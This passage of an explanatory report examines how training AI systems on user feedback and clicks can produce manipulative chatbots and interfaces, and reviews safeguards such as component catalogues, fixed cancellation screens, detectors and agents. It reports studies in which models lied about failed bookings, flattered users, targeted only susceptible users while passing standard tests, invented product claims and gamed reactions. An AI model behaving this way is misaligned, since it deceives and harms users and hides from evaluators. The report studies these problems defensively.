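| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed, which the user could not see | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or put the user off making it |
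| Advice on a risky action | The user took the risk and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had mostly behaved well. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one that was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

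The researchers had set up the simulated users to reward these answers, and they concede that the risky-advice setting is unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many real people would give a thumbs-up to encouragement to gamble. It does show that if users reward harmful answers, an ordinary training method can quickly teach a model to give them, even if the model has had safety training.

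Most people presumably would not reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy-style setting with only a small share of susceptible users. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with a memory feature might have. The notes implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that everyone else made their own decisions. When just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible, so the model could use other differences between the two groups.

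This resembles the rule in the previous section that showed the pressuring cancellation screen only to hurried visitors. This selective behavior also made the problem hard to notice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original model.

### Did safety data and filters help?

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

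As a second safeguard, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, filtered out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions of the filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather, and the filter often failed to flag this as harmful. In the therapy-style and political settings, the filter flagged most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

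The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. If a model trained to keep people subscribed behaved similarly, and someone asked why it had made the cancel link grey, it might answer that grey was better for the user, even if that had little to do with the cause.

### Sales pitches for simulated customers

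In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perform three tasks. The models wrote campaign statements for political candidates, social media posts about news articles, and sales pitches based on real Amazon descriptions of electronics. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personal histories, who compared two versions and chose one.

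The first training method taught the model to write more like the versions that most of the audience preferred. The second also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new products. They had instructed the models to stay truthful, and used GPT-4o to look for pitches that misrepresented the product.

| Model and training | Contests won against the original | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
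|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

El and Zou's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different runs. The run that gained 6.3 percentage points had 5.7% more misleading pitches, and the run with 14.0% more gained 5.9 points. The 14.0% is also a relative increase from a low rate. It means about 27 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 23, which could easily be chance. Qwen had the largest relative increase in misleading pitches but won hardly any additional contests, so in these runs misleading claims don't seem to be what made pitches successful.

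I think the sales result is still more than noise, because El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar traits, and misrepresentation rose in all four of those runs too. The largest increase was from 2.44% to 3.58%. Eight increases in eight runs are harder to explain by chance, although pairs of runs share the same starting figure. Qwen also won more contests with this audience, by 4.0 and 7.8 points.

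The other tasks gave mixed results. After training on the first audience's comments, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, the clearest increase in the paper. Llama's posts also won more contests, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Llama's campaign statements won 54.9% of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 5.08% to 6.41%. After training on the second audience's comments, disinformation in campaign statements did not increase on average.

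One product in the sales task was a case for a Garmin watch. The original model's pitch did not mention the material. After training on preferred pitches, the pitch included "high-quality materials", and after training on comments as well, it described soft, flexible silicone. Silicone was not in the product description, and the simulated audience could not inspect the product to check.

El and Zou also tested the sales result on people, who compared product descriptions from the original Llama model and the version trained on comments. People preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation, so the gain in persuasion carried over to real readers. But they only judged which description would make them more likely to buy. They didn't buy anything, so they had no chance to find out that a claim was false.

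### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started the rollout on a Thursday, changed the system prompt late that Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version the next day.

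OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT‑4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a training signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

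OpenAI called this account an early assessment and published no figures. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so we can't tell how sycophantic the model would have been without the ratings.

OpenAI reported that its tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and that users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test before launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test could hardly have corrected for the sycophancy, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had probably contributed to it.

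OpenAI noticed within days, helped by user feedback. A model that misbehaved with only a small group, like the one in the 2% experiment, would probably draw fewer complaints and take longer to find.

### Hearts and clicks at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, which describes a live test of Meta's chatbot, is the best source for numbers from a product experiment. The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot using a reward model that predicted users' heart reactions, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The versions differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

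The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the aggressive version received 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, and safety scores also fell. Refusals caused part of the conflict between getting more hearts and staying safe, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one.

In the aggressive version, the share of answers containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said it repeatedly to users who were still typing. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is the error described in the previous section, where a proxy is correlated with a good result but doesn't cause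 it.

The goodbyes were easy to find by counting a word, but the researchers admit that reading samples and measuring positive tone would miss subtler changes. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where an emotionally manipulative answer could do particular harm, but the paper reports no separate test for manipulation.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* describes AdLlama, a Meta model trained using data on people's clicks to suggest new wordings for an advertiser's text. Its reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of past ads that differed only in wording, so the difference in clicks gave some evidence of the wording's effect. In a ten-week test in 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received suggestions either from AdLlama or from a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama's click-through rate was 6.7%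 higher than the other model's, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Advertisers who had AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads.

If training ran too long, the text became irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers dealt with this by checking the scores against a second reward model and asking people to compare a few outputs. These checks measured text quality, and the researchers reported no test of whether the ads had become more misleading or pressuring, so the extra clicks may have come from clearer writing or from false urgency. Advertisers chose which suggestions to publish and could edit them first, a review that a generated interface would lack.

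### Netflix's homepage

*GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Netflix, came closer to generated interfaces. It describes a model that composes a viewer's homepage when the viewer opens it. The model receives the person's viewing history, profile, device and time of day, then chooses the rows and the titles in each row, from top to bottom. It cannot write a sentence or create a new button, so it works like a component catalogue that contains only rows of films and series.

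The model first learned to reproduce successful homepages from Netflix's existing system. The researchers then trained it on what viewers did. Watching a whole series in one night earned a high score, watching ten minutes of a film earned a low one, and an abandoned title counted against the page. Netflix had tuned these scores to reflect long-term satisfaction rather than simply counting clicks.

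In a 14-day test against the existing homepage, the best version raised Netflix's main engagement measure by 0.24%, with a margin of error from 0.17% to 0.30%. The researchers call this one of the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years. The homepage also showed a different mix of new and established titles, of series and films, and of titles with higher and lower "engagement quality", which the researchers had not aimed for. They suspect that the model was personalising more precisely and had exposed flaws in the scores.

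These changes show that a model trained on behaviour can change what a layout presents in ways its developers neither requested nor predicted. They are not evidence of manipulation, and Wang and colleagues say they may not be bad. The researchers could see the changes because each title belongs to a known category, whereas greyness and guilt-inducing wording have no labels unless somebody adds them.

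Wang and colleagues also trained a version to maximise a predicted score for the whole page. By early December 2026, Netflix had not reported launching it. The main difficulty was evaluating it, because the model that judged its pages was the same one whose score it was trained to maximise. The researchers list personalised interface components, row sizes and artwork as possible extensions, which would give the model more ways to influence viewers.

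Other work covers parts of the same process:

- *PageLLM* (2025) used a language model to optimise whole pages of shopping results. In a test of more than a week with over 10 million people, the value of sales rose by 0.44% and purchases per user by 1.01%.
- *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that studied web forms and predicted that centred forms with a soft shadow would get more sign-ups. A large consumer brand tried this on live traffic and got 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 on its usual page.
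- Google received a patent in January 2026 for landing pages that a model assembles in real time. According to PPC Land's *Google's patent to replace your website with an AI page*, the system would use a person's search history and data on how the original page had performed. Passages quoted by Search Engine Journal say that the score of the original page can depend on its conversion rate. That doesn't mean that Google would train the generator on conversions, or that it has built the product.

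None of these sources reports a check for manipulation. In the form experiment, sign-ups more than quadrupled, whereas better wording raised clicks on Facebook ads by 6.7%. The comparison is rough, since the tasks and starting points differ, but it suggests that an optimiser can raise responses more by changing layout than by changing text. Some of the extra sign-ups may have come from people who noticed the form for the first time, and others from people who filled it in to get it out of the way.

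### What carries over from text to screens?

The same training method can be used for generated interfaces almost unchanged. A web page is also text that a model writes, so an operator can reward pages that keep customers, just as Meta rewarded ads that got clicks. Operators can also have the information needed to single people out. A streaming service may know that a customer has abandoned two forms this month, which could serve the same purpose as the notes in the therapy-style chats.

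Models that generate interfaces may start from a worse point. Williams and colleagues began with a model that mostly gave good advice, and training still led it to give harmful answers. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, just over half of the shopping components generated under the baseline prompt already contained a manipulative design. A model can only learn to repeat what it sometimes produces, and a model generating interfaces would produce these designs often.

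Deception is also easier to reward with clicks than with thumbs-up ratings. A chatbot has to please the user, at least for a moment, to get a thumbs-up, but a screen can get a click on "Keep my plan" just by making that button easier to find than the alternative.

The safeguards used for chatbots may transfer less well to interfaces. Shi and colleagues point out that chatbots manipulate through tone and framing, whereas interfaces do so through visual structure. A filter that checks only the text could miss an almost invisible cancel link, so it would have to inspect the page as the customer sees it.

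Models may also learn more slowly in practice. Simulated users rate every conversation, while real users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* warns that long-term signals such as retention are harder to predict from individual answers. A cancellation screen gives a clear result immediately, but each customer rarely sees one.

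A rough calculation shows how much data an operator would need. Suppose a pressuring screen raises retention from 20% to 45%, but only among 2% of customers. The average rises by half a percentage point, and a conventional A/B test would need about 100,000 customers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that. If the system can already recognise the susceptible 2%, it needs only about 50 of them per version, or 2,600 customers in total per version. So a model with good customer data could learn to use the screen on this group long before an employee who watches only the average would notice any effect. (A real system would first have to work out who belongs to the group, which takes more data.)

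### Could simulated customers stand in for real ones?

Testing on simulated customers is cheaper than waiting for real ones, so companies have a reason to try it. *SimGym* (2026) has AI agents browse different versions of online shops as buyers, then compares how often the agents and real people add products to the cart. A service could use similar agents to train an interface generator.

We don't know how well this would work for manipulative designs. Li and colleagues note that predicting how a design affects real behaviour remains difficult. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) explains that reported accuracy can mislead because published collections of A/B tests mostly contain successes. A model that always picks the new version over the old one can therefore be right about 75–85% of the time.

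Agents may also be susceptible to different designs than people are. *DECEPTICON* (2025) finds that manipulative designs are particularly effective at steering AI agents that use websites. But an agent that reads a page's code will find a pale grey link as easily as a black one, while a tired person on a phone may miss the grey one. Training on such agents' reactions could therefore produce designs that manipulate agents but not people, or miss designs that work only on people.

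The most important question here is how often real customers reward a screen that harms them, and simulations are weakest at answering it. Williams and colleagues had to assume an answer. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented claims because they know things that simulated users don't. That knowledge might protect someone who buys a watch case sold as silicone and finds that it isn't, but it would help less when a subscription continues without the customer noticing.

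### Are ratings safer than clicks?

Most interface generators described in recent research are trained on whether their pages work and look good, not on what customers do. *WebGen-R1* (2026) rewards a model for websites that function and look attractive. *WebVibe* (2026) replays generated sites in a browser to check that their pages and controls behave correctly. The final reward in *When Interfaces Speak* first checks for broken or empty screens, then scores quality and accessibility. These signals don't directly reward a model for keeping people subscribed, but they might not penalise a manipulative screen either, since a fake countdown can run perfectly and look attractive.

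An operator could instead ask people how clear or useful a screen was. Ratings share some of the weakness of clicks, because people can only rate what they notice. A cancellation page that omits the date when charges restart has less text and may seem clearer. Deliberate feedback isn't automatically safe, since the GPT-4o update and the goodbyes at Meta both involved ratings.

Still, ratings and clicks fail in different circumstances. A customer who gets lost on the page and gives up trying to cancel counts as a success if the measure is retention, but will probably rate the page poorly. A manipulative screen can earn good ratings only if users find it pleasant or don't notice the manipulation. Training on ratings would therefore tend to discourage obstruction, but could leave hidden information and flattering offers in place.

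It also matters who does the rating. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are somewhat safer than users, because the model usually knows nothing about them and can't adapt to their individual weaknesses. Paid raters can still be misled. The same paper cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human judgments learned to convince people that wrong answers were right. Paid raters may also miss what matters to someone trying to cancel a subscription, because they have no subscription themselves.

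Ratings of screens also vary widely between people. Agreement among the 20 people in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An average of such ratings therefore poorly predicts any one customer's reaction. Training on each customer's own ratings would solve that problem, but it would also let the model learn what that customer fails to notice.

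A better signal would be whether people got what they came for. On a cancellation page, the database check in *When Interfaces Speak* would count a success when someone asks to cancel and the charges stop. Hiding the cancel link would lower the score. The measure would still have to allow for customers who freely change their minds, and a service would have to accept a score that rises when it loses a subscriber.

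## What can stop a manipulative screen before anyone sees it?

Even a model trained on a well-chosen score will sometimes produce a manipulative cancellation screen, so an operator also needs safeguards that work on individual screens. Some limit what the model can compose. Others check or rewrite the page afterwards, or rely on the customer's own software to handle it. Researchers have tested several of these safeguards on fixed web pages, screenshots and test sites, but as of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test on live generated interfaces.

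### What does a component catalogue rule out?

A component catalogue acts earliest because it limits what the model can put on a screen. *Portal UX Agent* (2025) calls this approach "bounded generation". Software checks each layout against a schema, a formal description of the components and the settings each one accepts. The app can refuse to display a layout that doesn't match.

Limiting the streaming service's model to a catalogue of ready-made components would stop it from disguising what a control does. The catalogue's close button always closes the window, so the model can't draw an "X" that opens an offer. It can't imitate a warning from the phone's operating system unless somebody has put one in the catalogue, and it can't write code that makes the cancel button ignore the first tap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a curated library partly for security, since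 a model that writes its own code could produce a form that sends people's data to an unexpected address.

The catalogue doesn't restrict the order of components, their wording, their defaults or what the model leaves out. Suppose it contains headings, paragraphs, option lists, a large button and a text link. The model can list everything the customer will lose before it mentions cancelling, pushing the cancel link off the bottom of a phone screen. It can label that link "Other choices", preselect "Pause for a month" and leave out the date when charges restart. The layout would still match the schema, because every part is in the catalogue and every setting is valid. *ABRA* (2026) notes that systems such as A2UI make the components reusable, but not the meaning of the interaction. The software registers the link as part of the screen, with no record that it is the customer's only way to cancel.

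Larger components would close some of these gaps. A "choice" component could always draw its options as identical buttons, and a "cancellation" component could require the end date and the final charge. The model would still write the labels, but it would have fewer ways to favour one option. If the components kept growing, the catalogue would eventually contain a complete cancellation page with a few blanks, which is nearly a fixed screen.

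### Keeping some screens fixed

An operator can let a model build most of its interface but use human-made screens for consent, payment and cancellation. When someone types "cancel my subscription", the app opens the same page it shows everyone, so staff can review that page in advance. Customers lose little, because few need a personalized cancellation page, and they can still change the language or enlarge the type through ordinary settings.

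A mistake on one of these screens can lose someone money or privacy and may be hard to undo. An OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf already asks for confirmation before similar steps, such as financial transactions and new subscriptions (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*).

A fixed screen can still be manipulative. The experiments on grey buttons and hidden terms all used fixed screens, and a retention team can design a more manipulative page than a model would. Using a fixed screen makes a review possible, but someone still has to do the review.

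Generated screens can still obstruct customers before they reach a fixed cancellation page. For example, when a customer asks to cancel, the model might first compose a page of discounts with a link to the fixed page at the bottom. The app should therefore recognise a request to cancel and go straight to the fixed page. This recommendation is based on how such systems work, since no published experiment seems to have compared fixed and generated cancellation pages.

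### Rules that software can check

An operator can set rules for the screens that a model composes and check each one before displaying it. Irmak's (2026) master's thesis, *Design and Development of a Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated User Interfaces*, describes a checker for interfaces generated at design time. It applies fixed tests first, then uses a language model for problems those tests can't settle. Its 15 rules cover accessibility, usability and ethics. It labels findings as confirmed, potential or impossible to evaluate, because the evidence may be incomplete. A screenshot, for example, doesn't show where a link leads. In one test, the checker confirmed that some text in a clinic's interface had too little contrast, and the text passed after a corrective prompt.

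A contrast rule would reject some grey cancel links. The main accessibility standard for the web sets a minimum contrast of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text, and a common light grey on white has about 2.8 to 1. But a link in a darker grey would pass and still be much easier to miss than a large coloured button, so the rules also need to compare the options.

| Rule | How software could check it | What could still get through |
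|---|---|---|
| The cancel button is as large and as prominent as the button to stay | Measure both on the displayed page | "Keep my plan" next to "Give up my benefits" |
| Cancelling takes no more steps than joining | Count the screens and compulsory fields in each process | A single step with a confusing question |
| Every screen has a visible way back | Look for a working control that shows without scrolling | A way back that erases what the customer has typed |
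| The page states when access ends and what the customer still owes | Compare the text with the account database | Correct facts in the middle of a long paragraph |

Software can apply the first rule only if it can identify the cancel button. In a catalogue, the operator can label the component as a cancel button. With free code, the checker has to infer which button cancels from its label and what happens after a click.

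The rules that are easiest to check may not cover the most effective designs. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) added manipulative designs to 55 real websites without telling the 29 participants, who were doing everyday tasks such as shopping. Nobody chose an unwanted option because it was more prominent, but participants avoided trick wording in only 46.7% of cases, preselected options in 44.1% and hidden information in 17.6%.

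This seems to conflict with Zac and colleagues' finding that a grey "Reject" button nearly doubled the share of people who chose an amount to pay. Their participants were deciding whether they wanted a product, whereas Guo and colleagues' participants had a task to finish and little interest in extra offers. They were also mostly young and well educated. A rule on equal prominence is still worth having, but an operator also needs to check for preselected options and missing facts. The first check is easy, and the second is possible if someone has listed the necessary facts beforehand. Judging the wording requires a person or a model that can read it.

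### Can software recognise manipulation?

Rule-based detectors search a page for known features, such as a countdown or the phrase "only 2 left". Vision-based detectors analyse a screenshot. UIGuard, a 2023 tool for mobile apps, finds the elements in the screenshot and matches them against known manipulative designs. Both kinds of detector recognise only the types of manipulative design they were built for. *DeceptiLens* (Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which the existing tools together covered about half of the known types.

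A detector can have a high accuracy figure because its task is narrow. *Don't Detect, Just Correct* (Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a detector built on GPT-3.5 Turbo with an identification rate of 92.57%, but it worked on snippets of text, so it could not have detected a visual cue such as a grey link.

Kocyigit and colleagues used GPT-4o, which can read both text and images, to detect 13 types of manipulative design in screenshots, including countdowns, bad defaults and shaming. For each screenshot, their software retrieved relevant passages from two research papers on manipulative design, asked the model whether one particular type was present, and had it list the visible evidence before answering. The team compared the model's answers with the judgments of 14 researchers who had published on the subject, three of whom judged each screenshot.

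All three agreed on 71.6% of the screenshots. The model matched them on 88.7% of these and found every manipulative design. It matched the majority on only 57.1% of the disputed screenshots. The paper gives an overall accuracy of 90.5%, which can't be right if both of these figures are correct, because their weighted average is about 80%.

The false alarms matter more to an operator. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 74 screenshots, which would mean the model flagged 13 of the 23 that most experts considered free of the design in question. The researchers deliberately included harmless screens that resembled manipulative ones, so a detector should do better on ordinary screens, but even a much better one would produce many false alarms.

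### When most alarms are false

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of manipulative screens, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly passes 95% of harmless ones. If 2% of a service's screens are manipulative, then among 10,000 screens:

- 200 are manipulative, and the detector flags 190 of them.
- 9,800 are harmless, and the detector flags 490 of them.

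Only 190 of the 680 flagged screens, or about 28%, are manipulative. In general, if *p* is the share of manipulative screens, the share of flags that are correct is

(*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)).

If 2% of screens are manipulative, a detector needs about 98% specificity for at least half of its flags to be correct. A detector that runs nine separate checks, one for each type of manipulation, will flag about 37% of harmless screens at least once if each check has 95% specificity and their errors are independent.

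How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged screen. If staff have to investigate each one, most of their work is wasted, and a customer can't wait for them. But if the app replaces a flagged screen with a plain fixed one, the 490 false alarms do little harm, and only 10 manipulative screens in 10,000 get through.

The calculation also changes when manipulative designs are common. Chen and colleagues found them in 81.9% of the membership-cancellation components that models had generated at design time. At a rate of 80%, nearly 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct, but 17% of the screens it passed would be manipulative. For a page with a rate that high, replacing the screen every time would be safer than relying on a detector.

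### Designs spread over several screens

Experts who worked with Kocyigit and colleagues complained that they often couldn't judge a screenshot without seeing the rest of the process. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) tested a detector based on GPT-5 that could click through a process itself. The agent followed the steps for requesting one's own data from companies that trade in personal data, stopping before it submitted anything. The researchers compared its findings with human labels for 100 websites.

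When its instructions included worked examples, the agent's labels were correct 86.7% of the time, but it found only 74.4% of the manipulative designs. Its performance depended strongly on where the evidence was. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, was 93.0% for unnecessary steps and 91.3% for distracting visual elements, both usually visible on one screen. The score was 66.7% for "privacy mazes", which scatter instructions over several pages, and 54.8% for hidden information, where the agent missed about six in ten cases.

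Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent had trouble combining details from different pages, perhaps because its record of earlier pages had been shortened. Some information was also in sections that open only when clicked. An agent has to reach the end of a process before it can judge it, and this one did so on 87% of the labelled websites and 79% of another 356.

Unlike the screens on these websites, the second screen of a generated cancellation process doesn't exist yet when the model displays the first, so no detector can inspect it. A question about why the customer is leaving, a discount and a request to confirm may each look reasonable alone, but together they can wear someone down. An operator could instead limit the whole process, for example to two screens between asking to cancel and cancelling, and have the app open the fixed page once the model reaches that limit.

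### Could a model repair the page?

Schäfer and colleagues skipped detection. They gave GPT-4o the code of a web page with the instruction "Make that less manipulative", then fed the result back to it, for ten rounds in all. They ran this process five times on each of 26 pages they had made themselves, 22 manipulative and 4 fair. They did the same with a longer first instruction that added 12 rules, for a total of 2,600 redesigns.

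Both versions of the instruction worked best after three rounds. With the short one, 69% of the manipulative pages became less manipulative, but the model broke the page in 16% of cases. With the longer one, 91% became less manipulative, including 72% with the manipulation fully removed, and 96% were no worse than before. The 91% figure is based on 110 redesigns, not all 2,600.

That figure may be optimistic. The researchers wrote the 12 rules after seeing what went wrong on the same 26 pages, and only one of them rated the results of the longer instruction. They also judged the pages by inspection, without testing whether people made better choices on them. The pages covered only interface interference and social engineering. Schäfer and colleagues left out most obstruction, sneaking and forced action because changing a page's code often can't remove them. If a service accepts cancellations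 only by telephone, a rewritten page can't provide a working cancel button.

Some of the failures would be serious on a real service. The model reversed the meaning of a trick question and didn't correct it in any later round. It also added a claim that customers could cancel a subscription at any time, which the original page didn't support. With the short instruction, it changed a product's size from XXL to XL, removed buttons, and sometimes made a button grey while removing guilt-inducing text. Whole pages improved at first and then got much worse in later rounds.

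Rewriting every screen could do more harm than good when few screens are manipulative. In the third round with the longer instruction, one of 20 redesigns of fair pages was worse than the original. If that rate held, rewriting 10,000 screens, 200 of them manipulative, would improve about 180 manipulative screens and damage about 490 fair ones. One failure in 20 is far too little evidence for a reliable estimate, but it suggests rewriting only flagged screens and then checking prices, dates and button functions against the original. Three rounds of rewriting would also make the customer wait longer.

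### Sending an agent instead

Customers could avoid the screen by asking an AI agent to cancel for them. An agent doesn't get tired or feel guilty, but manipulative designs can steer it too. *DECEPTICON* and *SusBench* both compared agents with people, and the two papers reported very similar results for people.

| Test | People steered | Agents steered |
|---|---|---|
| *DECEPTICON*, generated test sites | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% |
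| *DECEPTICON*, saved copies of real sites | 33.4% | 55.0–71.4% |
| *SusBench*, real sites with added designs | 32.5% | 31.7–37.6% |

Another benchmark, *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), reports a result between the other two. A single manipulative design diverted agents in 41% of tasks.

The instructions may explain part of the gap. Some tasks in *DECEPTICON* left a choice open, such as buying "the best" air fryer. One agent closed a pop-up urging it to buy a particular product, but after reasoning at length it took the message as a sign that the product was good and bought it. In *SusBench*, fake popularity claims typically promoted an unrequested offer, and agents declined about 93% of those offers. A request to cancel is similarly clear, so an agent might ignore a discount. It might still fail if cancelling is difficult, since obstruction steered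 agents in 86–100% of *DECEPTICON*'s generated tasks.

More capable models did not resist manipulation better in *DECEPTICON*. As the Qwen-2.5-VL model grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the share of tasks in which manipulative designs steered it rose from 38.5% to 73.7%. The increase may partly reflect competence, because the smallest version completed only 11.7% of tasks and may often have failed before it reached the manipulative design. These comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

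Agents can also notice the relevant detail and still fail to act on it. Tang and colleagues tested six agents on 16 types of manipulative design. Two agents saw that a box for sharing information was already ticked but left it ticked because they could finish the task without changing it. People made different mistakes, such as skimming past important text or creating an account out of habit.

An agent's ability to avoid manipulative designs also depends on the input it receives. Guo and colleagues found that agents working only from screenshots often missed the faint close button on a pop-up, while agents that also received the page's code usually found it. But the software that prepared the code sometimes separated a disguised advertisement from its "Advertisement" label, and two of the three agents using it then avoided fewer than half of these advertisements.

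Warning an agent about manipulative designs helps only partly. In *DECEPTICON*, describing the designs in the agent's instructions reduced their success by 12% on average, and having a second model point them out reduced it by 28.6%. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, trained a separate checker that approves or blocks each click. In training, the base penalty for approving a deceptive click was ten times the penalty for blocking a legitimate one. With the checker, one agent clicked on deceptive elements in 1.5% of test tasks, down from 23.5%, and completed more tasks. A smaller checker prevented all the deceptive clicks but reduced completed tasks from 43.5% to 35.5%. An agent that refuses to click on anything suspicious may fail to cancel a customer's subscription.

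A person can supervise the agent, with mixed results. Tang and colleagues had 22 people do half the tasks themselves and watch recordings of an agent doing the rest. They could reject what the agent did. Supervision improved avoidance of ten types of manipulative design, made no difference for four and reduced avoidance of two. Avoidance of bad defaults, for example, rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. But people tended to look only at what the agent had selected and noticed less of the rest of the page.

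It would be simpler if the streaming service let a customer's agent cancel directly, by sending an authenticated request and receiving a confirmation. There would then be no screen to manipulate the customer or the agent. But the service would have to offer this, and many websites obstruct agents instead. In Sun and colleagues' study, security barriers such as tests to check that a visitor is human caused about a quarter of the incomplete runs.

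### Changing what the system optimises

A system still optimised for retention will keep finding designs that the other safeguards miss. An interface generator trained with a rule about button size in place could learn to manipulate users through wording instead. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the filtered chatbot made a similar shift when it stopped lying about bookings and began discouraging users from making them.

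One remedy is to keep high-stakes screens out of the optimisation. If *H* is the set of requests that involve consent, payment or cancellation, the system maximises

average over *x* outside *H* of *M*(*x*, *π*(*x*)),

and uses a fixed screen for every request in *H*. As before, *π* is the rule that chooses the screen and *M* is the proxy.

The proxy that the system optimises also needs to change. If the system still optimises the account page for retention, it may learn to hide the link to the fixed cancellation page. It could instead optimise the account page for the measure suggested earlier, whether people got what they came for.

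An operator can also measure regret or count reversals, such as refund requests, renewed attempts to cancel and customers who leave soon after accepting an offer. Reversals are easy to count, but the count leaves out people who never notice the charge. To find them, the service could ask a random sample of retained customers two weeks later whether they had meant to stay, and offer a refund to anyone who hadn't.

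In the earlier invented example, 2 of the 20 hurried customers who stayed after seeing the neutral cancellation screen stayed unwillingly, compared with 27 of the 45 who stayed after seeing the pressuring one. If these customers were asked whether they regretted staying and all answered accurately, 10% would report regret after the neutral screen and 60% after the pressuring one. Fifty answers for each screen would probably be enough to show the difference.

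Real answers would be harder to interpret, because some people regret a fair offer that they understood and others invent a reason for staying. The service would therefore need to compare the results with those for a plain screen, and wait for the answers before choosing a winner. The survey should be a fixed screen outside the optimisation, or the system could learn to word the question so that fewer people admit to regret.

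### Which safeguards would an operator choose for itself?

Operators have their own reasons to use a component catalogue. It keeps the brand consistent, prevents many broken or inaccessible pages and reduces security risks. A fixed payment screen also helps an operator prevent fraud and failed payments. Rules against unreadable text and dead buttons are worth the effort wherever the operator wants customers to complete a task.

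Operators have less reason to make leaving easier. In the same invented example, showing everyone the neutral screen would give up the 7.5 points of retention gained by targeting hurried customers, and the operator would see that loss long before any benefit from customers' trust. Adding an instruction to the system prompt is easier, though Chen and colleagues' experiment gives only weak evidence that it works.

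Monge Roffarello, De Russis and Pellegrino built a plugin that flags attention-capturing designs, such as endless scrolling, and suggests alternatives before a product is finished (*Digital Wellbeing by Design*, 2025). The 15 professional designers who tried it found it helpful, but said some of its suggestions might conflict with their companies' engagement goals.

A provider could make the safer arrangement the default by including a fair cancellation page in its catalogue, so that operators who wanted something else would have to replace it. But the provider may lose operators' business if a competitor's tools retain more subscribers. Cancellation is therefore where operators are least likely to adopt strong safeguards unless the law requires them.

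## What does European Union law forbid?

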